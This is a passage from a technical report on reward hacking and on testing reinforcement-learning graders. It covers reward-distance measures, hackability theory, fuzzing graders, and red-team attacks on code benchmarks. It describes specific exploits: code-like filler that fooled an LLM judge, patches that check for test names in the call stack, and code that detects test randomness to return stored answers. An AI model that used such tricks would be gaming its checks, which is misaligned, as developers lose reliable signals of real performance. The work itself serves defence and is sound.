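Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance D limits the harm from training on the substitute. The loss, measured by the trusted reward R, is at most 16K‖R‖D ÷ (1 − γ). ‖R‖ is the overall size of the reward, and K grows when the sample under-represents the moves that the best policies make. With γ at 0.99, D is multiplied by 1,600 even before multiplying by K and ‖R‖, so the guarantee is weak unless D is tiny.

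The choice of sample matters in practice as well. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to fool their own measure. It matches the true reward in a maze except near one remote spot, where it pays more than the real goal. They compared it with a reward that a model had learned from correct examples:

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True score after training |
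|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from examples | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a score of −5.2. Mirage looked like the better substitute on random or expert moves because neither kind of agent went near the remote spot. The measure would also miss any exploit that doesn't appear in the sampled rollouts.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC's averages include moves the environment may not allow, for which a learned reward can give meaningless values. It proposes DARD, which accounts for how the environment responds to actions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of measures that give a distance of zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. In tests on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the correlation between distance and actual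 loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC measure.

STARC distances are harder to estimate in larger tasks. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a safely shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71. A tester could use such estimates to rank candidates, but not to decide that one is close enough.

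All these measures need a trusted reward to compare against, and Gleave and colleagues say one is rarely available outside benchmarks. For language models, a small set of expert marks could take its place. When a model gives one answer and gets one score, EPIC reduces to subtracting each prompt's average from the scores and correlating what remains. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar simplification for tasks where success depends only on reaching a goal.

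### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

People who can't write down a trusted reward can often say which of two attempts is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare such judgements with the order that a reward implies. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is:

σ = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The result runs from −1 to 1.

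A driving reward might give 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. They would agree with the reward on the other five of the six pairs that these four options form, so the rank correlation is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. That is fairly high, even though the one disagreement is about whether to accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, so a reviewer should also look at which pairs disagree.

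Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of finished reward functions for a version of Booth and colleagues' grid world. They picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65 percent of the time without the coefficient, 93 percent with it, and 95 percent when they also saw a chart of the rankings. Reported workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. Participants also took about half as long on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the times don't include producing the ranking.

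The ranking covered only 12 attempts, but using 1,200 gave nearly the same coefficients in this small world. The ranking was based on the task's true score, so the study shows how the coefficient behaves when the expert is always right.

Designing a reward from scratch is harder than choosing between two. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. This time a person had judged the example landings. All participants could see how their weights scored each example, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The reported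 average and standard error for the group of five imply that one person's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four rewards hardly ever worked. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

A reward function written by a language model still needs this check. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) reports tests on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway driving. Giving Gemini 3 a very detailed description of the goal often produced no better alignment than giving it none. The researchers got better results by having the model propose a few measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of a lockdown, and then fitting the weights to preferences between imagined outcomes, which were produced without an agent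 acting in the environment. The preferences came from a known reward function or a language model, so the study doesn't show how well people would answer the same questions.

### Why no reward gets a general certificate

All these checks test only a sample of a reward function's behaviour. A stronger guarantee would be that a higher score never means worse work, whatever policy training produces. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

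One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

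But the reward for two rooms also fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, gets an expected reward of 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the owner. A robot that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen gets a lower expected reward, 0.5, but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the possible policies include some region in which every small adjustment is available, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward sets its own weights, and unless both sets of weights rank the policies identically, some small adjustment raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when considering only policies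 that score close to the maximum, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in a given situation, because both groups leave room for small adjustments.

A general certificate is therefore possible only for a reward that ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does. To check that a reward does this, the designer would need the true goal in a form a computer could calculate, and could then train on that goal directly.

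The theorem counts any disagreement, including those that training would never reach, so it is less damning than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. Under it, a policy with a low score and excellent results is evidence of hackability, even though an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a solution to climate change. They also cite experiments in which optimising an imperfect reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. A hackable reward may work well in a particular run, but calculation cannot guarantee that it will work in every run.

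### Keeping the model close to where it started

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies are restricted to a finite list, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line, a condition the original proof needed. The theorem guarantees only that some such partner exists, and the designer's own reward may not be it. The 2026 paper finds no comparable guarantee for errors in a simulated environment, such as one in which a language model predicts how a computer will respond.

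Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a more practical restriction. They require only that the designer's reward correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. Under their definition, hacking occurs when training on the designer's reward makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

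How much protection the correlation gives depends on how far training moves the model. Write r for the correlation and χ² for the change in how often the model takes each action in each situation, which is 0 if nothing changes. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the guarantee is:

true gain ≥ (measured gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) ÷ r

If r is 0.8, the measured gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25, so the model may have got worse. In experiments on traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose and language model training, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising χ² improved true performance more than optimising the reward alone.

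The guarantee weakens quickly when training makes a rare exploit more common. Suppose the base model uses an exploit once in 10,000 attempts and training raises this to one in ten. That shift alone adds about 0.1² ÷ 0.0001 = 100 to χ². With r at 0.8, the measured gain would have to exceed 6 standard deviations for the formula to guarantee any improvement. Estimating r also requires someone to supply true scores for a sample of the base model's work.

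### What an audit adds

The record of a training run contains only the grader's verdicts, not the true scores, so it looks the same whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong.

Moya and colleagues proved that this ambiguity prevents more than detection. Even an engineer who knows that the grader accepts some wrong answers can't tell from the record alone which ones they are. For any accepted answer, the record fits one account in which it is right and another in which it is wrong, and any method of deciding will be mistaken at least half the time under one of them. An automatic correction that relies on the record also can't guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking fewer right ones.

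These results show that reward curves and other statistics from the grader can't be relied on, but a competent reviewer can still judge accepted answers without the grader's help.

Moya and colleagues also tested how much auditing a model needed. They trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint fooled the grader. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4 percent of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. The researchers then audited accepted answers during training and used the results to steer the model away from the wrong ones. Correctness reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a random quarter.

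The task had one conspicuous exploit, and the model had seen examples of it before reinforcement learning began. The theoretical guarantee holds only if the audits cover every exploit the model uses, and a random quarter may miss some if there are many.

A one-off audit before training takes less work, and reviewers can use simple probability to calculate how reliable it is. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent would produce a clean sample only about 5 percent of the time. But if one accepted answer in 1,000 uses an exploit, a sample of 300 has only a 26 percent chance of including it, and training could make that exploit common. Engineers are more likely to find an exploit that rare by deliberately writing wrong answers and running the grader on them.

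## Unit tests and fuzzing on graders with known bugs

Engineers can test a grader as they test other software, by giving it task answers whose correct scores they already know. This doesn't require a training run, and if the grader is a program, an ordinary computer is enough.

Suppose a mathematics task asks how many litres a tank holds, and the correct answer is 12,000. An engineer can run five kinds of test:

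| Test | Answer given to the grader | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct answer | "Final answer: 12000" | Accept |
| Known wrong answer | "Final answer: 1200", or nothing at all | Reject |
| Edit that keeps the meaning | "Final answer: 12,000." | Accept |
| Edit that breaks the answer | "Final answer: 12001" | Reject |
| Strict and lenient graders compared | "Half of 12000 is 6000. Final answer: 6000" | Reject, though a lenient grader that takes the first number accepts |

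### Known answers

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) gives a recent example of the first two tests. The grader was a language model that compared final answers with an answer key. The researchers ran it on 473 constructed cases from three benchmarks, including exact answers, different answers, integers that were off by one, and blanks. It made three errors, each time accepting a blank answer.

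The grader was 99.4 percent accurate, and these errors did no harm because other software marked blank answers wrong. But in training, the same fault could make a run collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on mathematics problems ten times against an LLM judge. Five runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to submit blank answers.

### Edits with a known effect

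Writing test answers by hand is slow. Metamorphic testing instead uses a program to edit a known answer in ways whose effect on correctness is certain, so nobody has to judge the result. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) applied 43 kinds of edit to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four mathematics graders.

The best of the four graders accepted 95.2 percent of the equivalent answers. The worst, a popular library called Math-Verify set to read plain expressions, accepted 53.8 percent. With its default settings, Math-Verify accepted 79.9 percent, and the two configurations gave different results on about half of the pairs they were given. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures under the default settings. Xin scored each grader only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle, which took some judgement to determine.

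The edits that break an answer exposed a different fault. Three graders rejected every answer that was off by one. The fourth allowed an error of 0.01 percent, so it rejected all of these answers when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or above. For example, it would accept 12,001 litres for the tank. The average false-positive rate on these edits was 16 percent, which does not show that the errors start at a threshold.

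Testers also need to record crashes separately from rejections. The grader with the tolerance fault returned no verdict on 12.7 percent of the equivalent answers but was right about every one it judged, so the repair it needs is to how it reads answers, not how it compares them. If a grader crashed on every wrong answer and the tester counted crashes as rejections, its false-positive rate would appear to be zero.

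A tolerance fault can seriously harm training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately loosened an arithmetic grader's tolerance to 10 and 100 percent. By about step 50, the grader accepted nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and the model stopped improving. They then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side of the correct answer. The new grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the reward now pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate. Testers therefore can't rank graders by false-positive rate alone.

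### A strict grader against a lenient one

Differential testing runs two versions of a grader on the same answers, and a person reviews only the answers they grade differently. An answer that only the more lenient version accepts is either an exploit or correct work that the stricter version wrongly rejects.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tried this on three graders with planted bugs:

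- The mathematics grader took the first number anywhere in the answer as the final answer. It didn't require the model to mark its final answer, ignored contradictions between final answers, and accepted nearby values.
- The second graded tool calls, the requests by which a model uses other software, written in a structured format called JSON. It checked only that the required fields were present. It therefore accepted the wrong tool, wrong values, extra fields, duplicate fields, and a request buried in other text.
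- The code grader ran only the tests that the model could see, accepted a program that printed the expected result without returning it, and had no proper time limit.

Ray's fuzzer generated wrong answers from templates, one family of templates for each kind of mistake. Over ten runs with different random selections, the buggy graders accepted 83 percent of the wrong mathematics answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none. Ray also added the repairs one at a time:

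| Grader | Wrong answers accepted after each repair |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, 120 wrong answers | 100 at first; 28 after requiring a marked final answer; 28 after rejecting contradictions; 0 after tightening the tolerance |
| Tool calls, 500 wrong answers | 437 at first; 374 after checking the tool's name; 187 after checking the values; 124 after rejecting extra fields; 62 after rejecting duplicates; 0 after requiring the JSON request alone |
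| Code, 100 wrong answers | 55 at first; 26 after ignoring printed text; 0 after adding hidden tests |

Checking for contradictions removed nothing, perhaps because the marked final answer had already dealt with those cases. Applying the repairs in a different order might have changed how much credit each one got.

A grader that rejected everything would have matched the zeros on the tool-call and code sets, because those sets contained no correct answers. Ray ran a small separate test with 16 wrong programs and 4 correct ones. The buggy code grader accepted all 20, while the strict one accepted only the 4 correct programs.

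Ray then tested whether a search guided only by the scores would find the bugs. One method kept the highest-scoring templates and altered them. Another was a very simple form of reinforcement learning that adjusted how often it chose each template. With the buggy graders, both ended with average rewards between 0.97 and 1, but the strict graders accepted only 15 to 18 percent of the same answers. When the searches used the strict graders, reward and correctness matched exactly, which was guaranteed because Ray also used the strict graders to measure correctness.

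A third search counted how many tries it took to find an exploit. Two tries were enough in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics and 98 of 100 on tool calls. Random picking would do about as well. If 87 percent of the available answers are exploits, two random picks will include at least one 98 percent of the time. The result therefore reflects how common exploits were in the pool more than how hard they were to find.

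Existing software did better than the graders with planted bugs. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the correct value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. Whether that is a bug depends on what the task requires. A stricter grader rejected all 60 wrong answers and accepted all 40 correct ones. A standard JSON checker rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so the test didn't evaluate its rules.

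### Gaia2's tests and the exploit they missed

For an agent that sends emails and edits calendars, the "known correct answer" is a series of actions. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which agents run errands in simulated phone apps. For each task, a person recorded the shortest series of actions that completes it, counting only actions that change something. The grader tries to match each reference action to one of the agent's. It compares details such as an email's identifier exactly, uses an LLM judge for the wording of messages, and checks order and timing.

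Froger and colleagues derived unit tests by altering the reference actions in ways that should or should not change the grader's verdict. Under the grader's rules, swapping two independent actions should make no difference, while replying to the wrong email should turn a pass into a fail. These tests are quick to run after every change to the grader, but the researchers warn that they "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what real agents do.

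They therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The grader matched the labels 98 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the attempts it accepted were successful. A plain LLM judge with the same criteria matched them 72 percent of the time, and only 53 percent of the attempts it accepted were successful.

An early version of the grader still failed when the researchers used it as a reward. In the search tasks, only the final message to the user counts, and the agent learned to fill it with increasingly complicated strings that looked like code. The LLM judge accepted one such message even though it contained no meaningful information. Adding the same check on message style to every task stopped the exploit, and the researchers saw no further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

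Someone altering a sensible reference message is unlikely to produce page-long nonsense in template code. Hand-labelled attempts have a similar gap, because they show how a grader treats work that agents already produce, while training pushes agents towards work that scores well. Once an exploit like this is found, an engineer can add it to the unit tests so that later changes to the grader don't reintroduce it.

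### Correct answers that mathematics graders reject

Making a grader stricter can make it reject more correct work, and rule-based mathematics graders already reject correct answers often. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of these graders on answers from four training sets. More than 99 percent of the answers the graders accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86 percent of the correct answers on average, and 78 percent on the hardest set. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60 percent of the correct answers. Rules can fail to match equivalent answers, such as 180 minutes and 3 hours, or 0.5π and 90 degrees.

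The 38.5 percent figure that Gupta and Joshi cite and the 14 percent figure measure different things. The first comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and is the share of rejected answers that were correct, while the second is the share of correct answers that were rejected. If a model gives 700 correct and 300 wrong answers, and the grader rejects 14 percent of the correct ones and all the wrong ones, then 98 of its 398 rejections, or 25 percent, are mistakes. If the model improves to 900 correct and 100 wrong answers, 126 of the same grader's 226 rejections, or 56 percent, are mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that the grader itself also does worse on stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

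The two kinds of study disagree about the main cause. Xin found mostly spaces and punctuation, while the leading cause in Xu and colleagues' data was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key. Xin's edits are less common in real answers than in the test, so Xu and colleagues' result is the better guide to what a model will encounter, though Xin's is more useful for finding easy fixes.

Xu and colleagues also measured the effect during training, where the grader wrongly rejected about 20 percent of rollouts on average. Early in training, it marked every rollout wrong for 50 percent of the prompts, although only 35 percent had no correct rollout. The model learned nothing from its correct rollouts for the other 15 percent.

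One remedy is to send only the rejected answers to a second grader. Huang and colleagues used a small language model for this. It raised the trained model's average score on mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 and added about 26 percent to the training time. The second grader can introduce false positives of its own, and when they used one they had trained to be more accurate, the model being graded learned to exploit it.

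Some evidence favors accepting false negatives over false positives when an engineer has to choose. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, whereas false positives could stop or reverse it. Gupta and Joshi report a small difference in the same direction even with purely random errors. At the same value of J, a model scored 16.0 on code generation when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean grader.

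### How much 300 clean tests prove

If a grader rejects all of 300 wrong answers, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that its false-positive rate is below about 1 percent. After n tests with no false positives, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. The same arithmetic applies to auditing accepted answers, and medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that researchers should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects.

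A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would usually go unnoticed, but if training then produces 100,000 wrong rollouts, the grader will accept about 100 of them. A run of that size is not especially large, since each of Egashira and colleagues' small experiments used up to 128,000 rollouts.

On a hard task, training reinforces each of these errors strongly, because GRPO gives rare successes large advantages. The effects partly cancel if the 100 errors are unrelated accidents, but if they share a trick, each success makes the trick more likely in later rollouts, and the false-positive rate rises above 0.1 percent. A shared trick doesn't always spread, however. When Egashira and colleagues made a grader accept any answer containing a certain phrase, the rarer phrases tended to die out if they usually came with wrong answers, and could spread if they usually came with correct ones.

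More tests help, but the number needed grows quickly as the tolerated error rate falls. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) does the equivalent calculation for harmful outputs and finds that it takes more than 2,995 trials to bring the chance of missing a true rate of 0.1 percent below 5 percent. To expect no more than one accepted error per 100,000 wrong rollouts, the engineer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

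A program can generate that many edits in an afternoon, but the formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the wrong answers that training will produce. Three hundred versions of the same mistake are not independent, so they provide closer to one test's worth of evidence than 300.

Code adds a further difficulty because each task has its own tests and so, in effect, its own grader. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) shows that errors then cluster in particular tasks, where the same wrong program passes every time. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 attempts per task from the model and counted those that passed the task's usual tests (about three) but failed a set of about 100 extra tests. This count predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Because errors cluster by task, spreading attempts across all tasks can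 be more informative than concentrating them on a few.

### Planted bugs and natural ones

Researchers who plant bugs know how many there are to find, but planted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary software. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. Together, the fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in 16 of the programs. They found none of the 50 known security bugs that developers had introduced by accident in the same programs.

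The likely reason is that the planting software usually ran a program on a normal input and inserted bugs along the path the program took, which is also where fuzzers spend most of their time. Many of the planted bugs also had simple triggers, such as an input value equal to a constant. Natural bugs tend to sit in code that runs rarely, and the conditions that trigger them are harder to satisfy.

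Ray's experiment probably has the same bias, because the same person chose the bugs and the templates for finding them. For example, the code grader accepts printed text, and one family of templates prints text. The tolerance fault that Xin found is harder to find by chance. A tester whose cases all came from AIME, a mathematics contest with answers from 0 to 999, would never see it, no matter how many off-by-one answers they tried.

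Natural bugs may also be less harmful than planted ones. In Zhang's study, about half of the programs that passed the usual tests but failed the extra ones were truly wrong. The wrong programs look like honest attempts, and their share of the rewards didn't grow over 400 training steps. Models trained on the usual tests ended only 0.2 percentage points behind models trained on the extra ones. But the models were small and the runs were short, and a stronger model might learn to exploit the same gaps.

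Bundt and colleagues recommend planting bugs farther from commonly used code and giving them more complicated triggers. In a grader, one engineer could plant a fault that appears only when the answer is above 10,000 and contains a unit, and another engineer who hasn't seen the fault could try to find it.

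## Attacks on the tests used to grade code

A language model can act as the second engineer and look for faults that nobody planted. In adversarial probing, a tester asks a model for wrong code that passes a task's tests, then runs the code to confirm it is wrong. The method suits programming tasks because a fixed set of fuzzing templates can't find the gaps in every task's tests.

Most of the evidence comes from tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified. The model receives an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature in a real project) and writes a patch (a set of changes to the project's code). Hidden tests then grade the patch. The tester can also compare it with the project's own fix, known as the gold patch.

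Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 of these tasks. Rajan gave the first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, the issue, the tests that a repair must pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and told it not to submit that fix. It could propose up to three patches per task. Rajan ran the 127 patches in which the attacker was fairly confident, and 25 of them passed, on 14 tasks.

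A patch that passes the tests might simply be correct, so Rajan checked each one against the gold patch:

1. A program compares the changed lines in the two patches, ignoring spacing and comments. If they match, the patch is not an exploit.
2. If they don't match, a second model writes a probe, a short program that calls the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs. It also marks which inputs the issue describes.
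3. The probe runs twice on the gold patch, and Rajan discards any input that gives two different results.
4. The probe runs on the attacker's patch. If any result differs from the gold patch's, the patch counts as an exploit.

For three of the 14 tasks, only the gold fix itself had passed. For the other 11, or 22.4 percent of the 49, at least one patch that behaved differently had passed.

### Three patches for one task

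One of the 11 tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Binary data from a database, such as a stored image, can reach Django as a `memoryview`, a Python object that gives access to bytes held in memory. Django was sending visitors a text description of the object instead of the bytes. The gold patch converts the object with `bytes(value)`. The test supplies a `memoryview` containing the word "memoryview" and checks that Django returns the same word.

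Sonnet 4 wrote three patches, and all of them passed:

| What the patch does with a `memoryview` | What happens to a stored image |
|---|---|
| Always returns the word "memoryview" | The visitor gets that word |
| Decodes the bytes as text, then encodes them again | The code crashes, because image data is rarely valid text |
| Calls `value.tobytes()` | The visitor gets the image, as with the gold patch |

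The third patch is a correct repair, so a tester who counted every passing patch would report three exploits instead of two. One more test, using bytes that aren't valid text, would reject both exploits and still accept the correct repairs.

Some other exploits look less like incomplete repairs. In a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, one patch checks the chain of functions that called it and changes its behaviour only if it finds the names of two tests.

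### Why a rate must name its attacker

Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, both with and without the excerpt from the gold patch. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs:

| Attacker | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where it fails on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 57.8% | 21.8% |
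| Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker's ability and information as well as on the tests. A low rate from a weak attacker is therefore poor evidence about what a stronger model will find. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. Each run of Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt found exploits on 28 or 29 tasks, but the three runs together found them on 35, or 71 percent.

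The last column uses a stricter standard, because a patch can differ from the gold patch on some unusual input without being wrong. When Rajan read Sonnet 4's passing patches, only 8 of the 49 tasks had one that was clearly a hack. But the stricter standard can miss real failures. The patch that crashes on images fails in the very situation the Django issue describes, yet the probe marked that difference as outside the issue.

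These attackers all differ somewhat from a model in training, which would normally see neither the gold patch nor the hidden tests but would get many more attempts.

The sample is also small and not random. Rajan took the first tasks in the list, which come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 49 would be compatible with a true rate of about 13 to 36 percent.

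### Correct fixes that look like exploits

When Sonnet 5.5 didn't see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 supposed exploits that passed (31 percent) were the gold patch itself, compared with 6 of 141 (4 percent) when it saw an excerpt of it. An attacker that doesn't know the right answer can't deliberately avoid it, and when the right answer is only a line or two, it may also be the shortest patch that passes. Sonnet 5.5 labelled one of its supposed exploits "minimal true fix".

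Memorization is another possible explanation, since these repairs are public. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the task number and a short hint for a Django repair, the model reproduced the gold patch. That repair is one of the three false alarms from Rajan's first attack.

The first version of Rajan's study lacked the comparison with the gold patch and reported that 28.6 percent of the tasks were hackable. As support, it reported that across 134 AI systems, the flagged tasks had a pass rate 14.1 percentage points higher than other tasks of similar difficulty. But randomly chosen tasks of matching difficulty produce a gap that large about 8 percent of the time, and the gap shrank to 7.6 points once Rajan removed the false alarms.

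The gap was much larger, 28.6 points, for the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack. Most of this gap arose because an attacker can only hack a task it can pass, and such tasks tend to be easier in general. A modest difference remained after Rajan combined three attack runs and adjusted for this effect. Higher scores on the flagged tasks are therefore weak evidence that an audit is right, and running the exploits is a much better check.

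### Wrong fixes in training data

The same comparison works on code already used to train a model. SWE-smith is a public collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working projects. Its developers released 5,016 rollouts that they had used to train an open coding model. They kept only rollouts whose patches passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. However, the model learned by imitating these rollouts, not by reinforcement learning.

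Rajan recovered the patches from 3,973 of the rollouts. Only 280 matched the gold patch, which is unsurprising because a bug can have many correct repairs. Rajan then probed 873 of the patches that didn't match, taking one per task:

| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved differently from the gold patch on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Behaved differently on an input that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
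| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made the final judgement after reading the issue, both patches and the probe's results. It considered 91 of the 169 differences harmless, such as those in order or format, and 18 unclear, so treating every difference as an error would have overstated the problem. In 15 of the harmless cases, the model's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did.

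A second model reviewed the same 169 cases without seeing these verdicts. It agreed about 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and called another 32 patches wrong, so the rate is 6.4 percent if both reviewers must agree and 10.5 percent if either is enough. No person labelled any of the cases, but the reviewers could only dismiss differences that running the code had found, which limits the harm from a wrong verdict.

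One of the wrong fixes detected the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a stored table. Another removed security checks from a login system. Rajan found that wrong fixes were less common in two other public sets, making up 5.4 percent of 485 probed patches in R2E-Gym and 2.3 percent of 384 in NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

These rates are far below the attack rates because the models were trying to solve the tasks rather than looking for exploits. Rajan didn't test whether the wrong fixes made the trained model worse.

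### Repairing the tests

A test added to reject an exploit, the obvious response, can also reject the gold patch. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 tasks and ran each one on the gold patch first. The gold patch failed 65 (61.9 percent) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result.

Adding one of those tests to a training task whose grader accepts some wrong work would make the grader reject the known correct answer. One of the bad tests required a Django function to decode HTML, although the function's purpose is to encode it.

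A useful test must also fail on the exploit. Rajan asked an LLM judge whether each test would block its exploit and then ran the tests to find out. Over four repair runs, the judge answered yes 92 times, and execution could settle 61 of those cases:

| What happened when Rajan ran the test | Without the gold-patch check | After the gold-patch check |
|---|---|---|
| It accepted the gold patch and rejected the exploit | 5 | 26 |
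| It rejected the gold patch | 14 | 0 |
| It accepted both | 0 | 16 |

Even after the gold-patch check removed the worst tests, the judge was wrong in 16 of 42 cases (38 percent). In the run without that check, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

Rajan's own software had also failed without raising an error. Three of the four repair runs read the exploits from a file that another run had replaced, so 19 of their 20 target exploits were not the ones Rajan had verified. This mistake partly caused the low number of successful repairs in those runs.

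Models can still write useful repair tests if the tests are run to determine which ones to keep. By the latest version of the study, Rajan had confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith rollouts and had working tests for 290 of them. Each test passes on the gold patch and fails on the wrong fix.

### Repairs that reject other correct solutions

A test can accept the gold patch and reject every other correct solution. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem while repairing graders automatically in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. Their method uses three models in turn. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the grader to block it, and a solver attempts the task properly to check that the grader still accepts correct work.

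On KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics processors, the researchers saved money by using the reference solution in place of the solver. One of the fixer's changes disabled a standard way of loading custom code, which the task's instructions demonstrate but the reference solution never uses. The final grader blocked every attack in the evaluation but also rejected every legitimate solution by two strong models. Relaxing two of its defences raised acceptance to 98 percent for one model and 92 percent for the other, and the grader still blocked all the attacks.

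The researchers used a real solver on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line. The success rate of attacks by a stronger model than the hacker fell from 39 to 17 percent, but the pass rate of legitimate attempts also fell, from 76 to 65 percent. The solver had shown that each repaired grader accepted at least one approach, but some graders no longer accepted other legitimate approaches.

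A later version of the method by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, also runs known good solutions after each change. It grades the work in a separate container, an isolated copy of the environment that the agent can't alter. The success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks fell from 69.9 to 12.1 percent, while the pass rate of legitimate attempts changed by only about two percentage points. But when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, 63.1 percent of its attacks succeeded.

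### Audits that measure opposite errors

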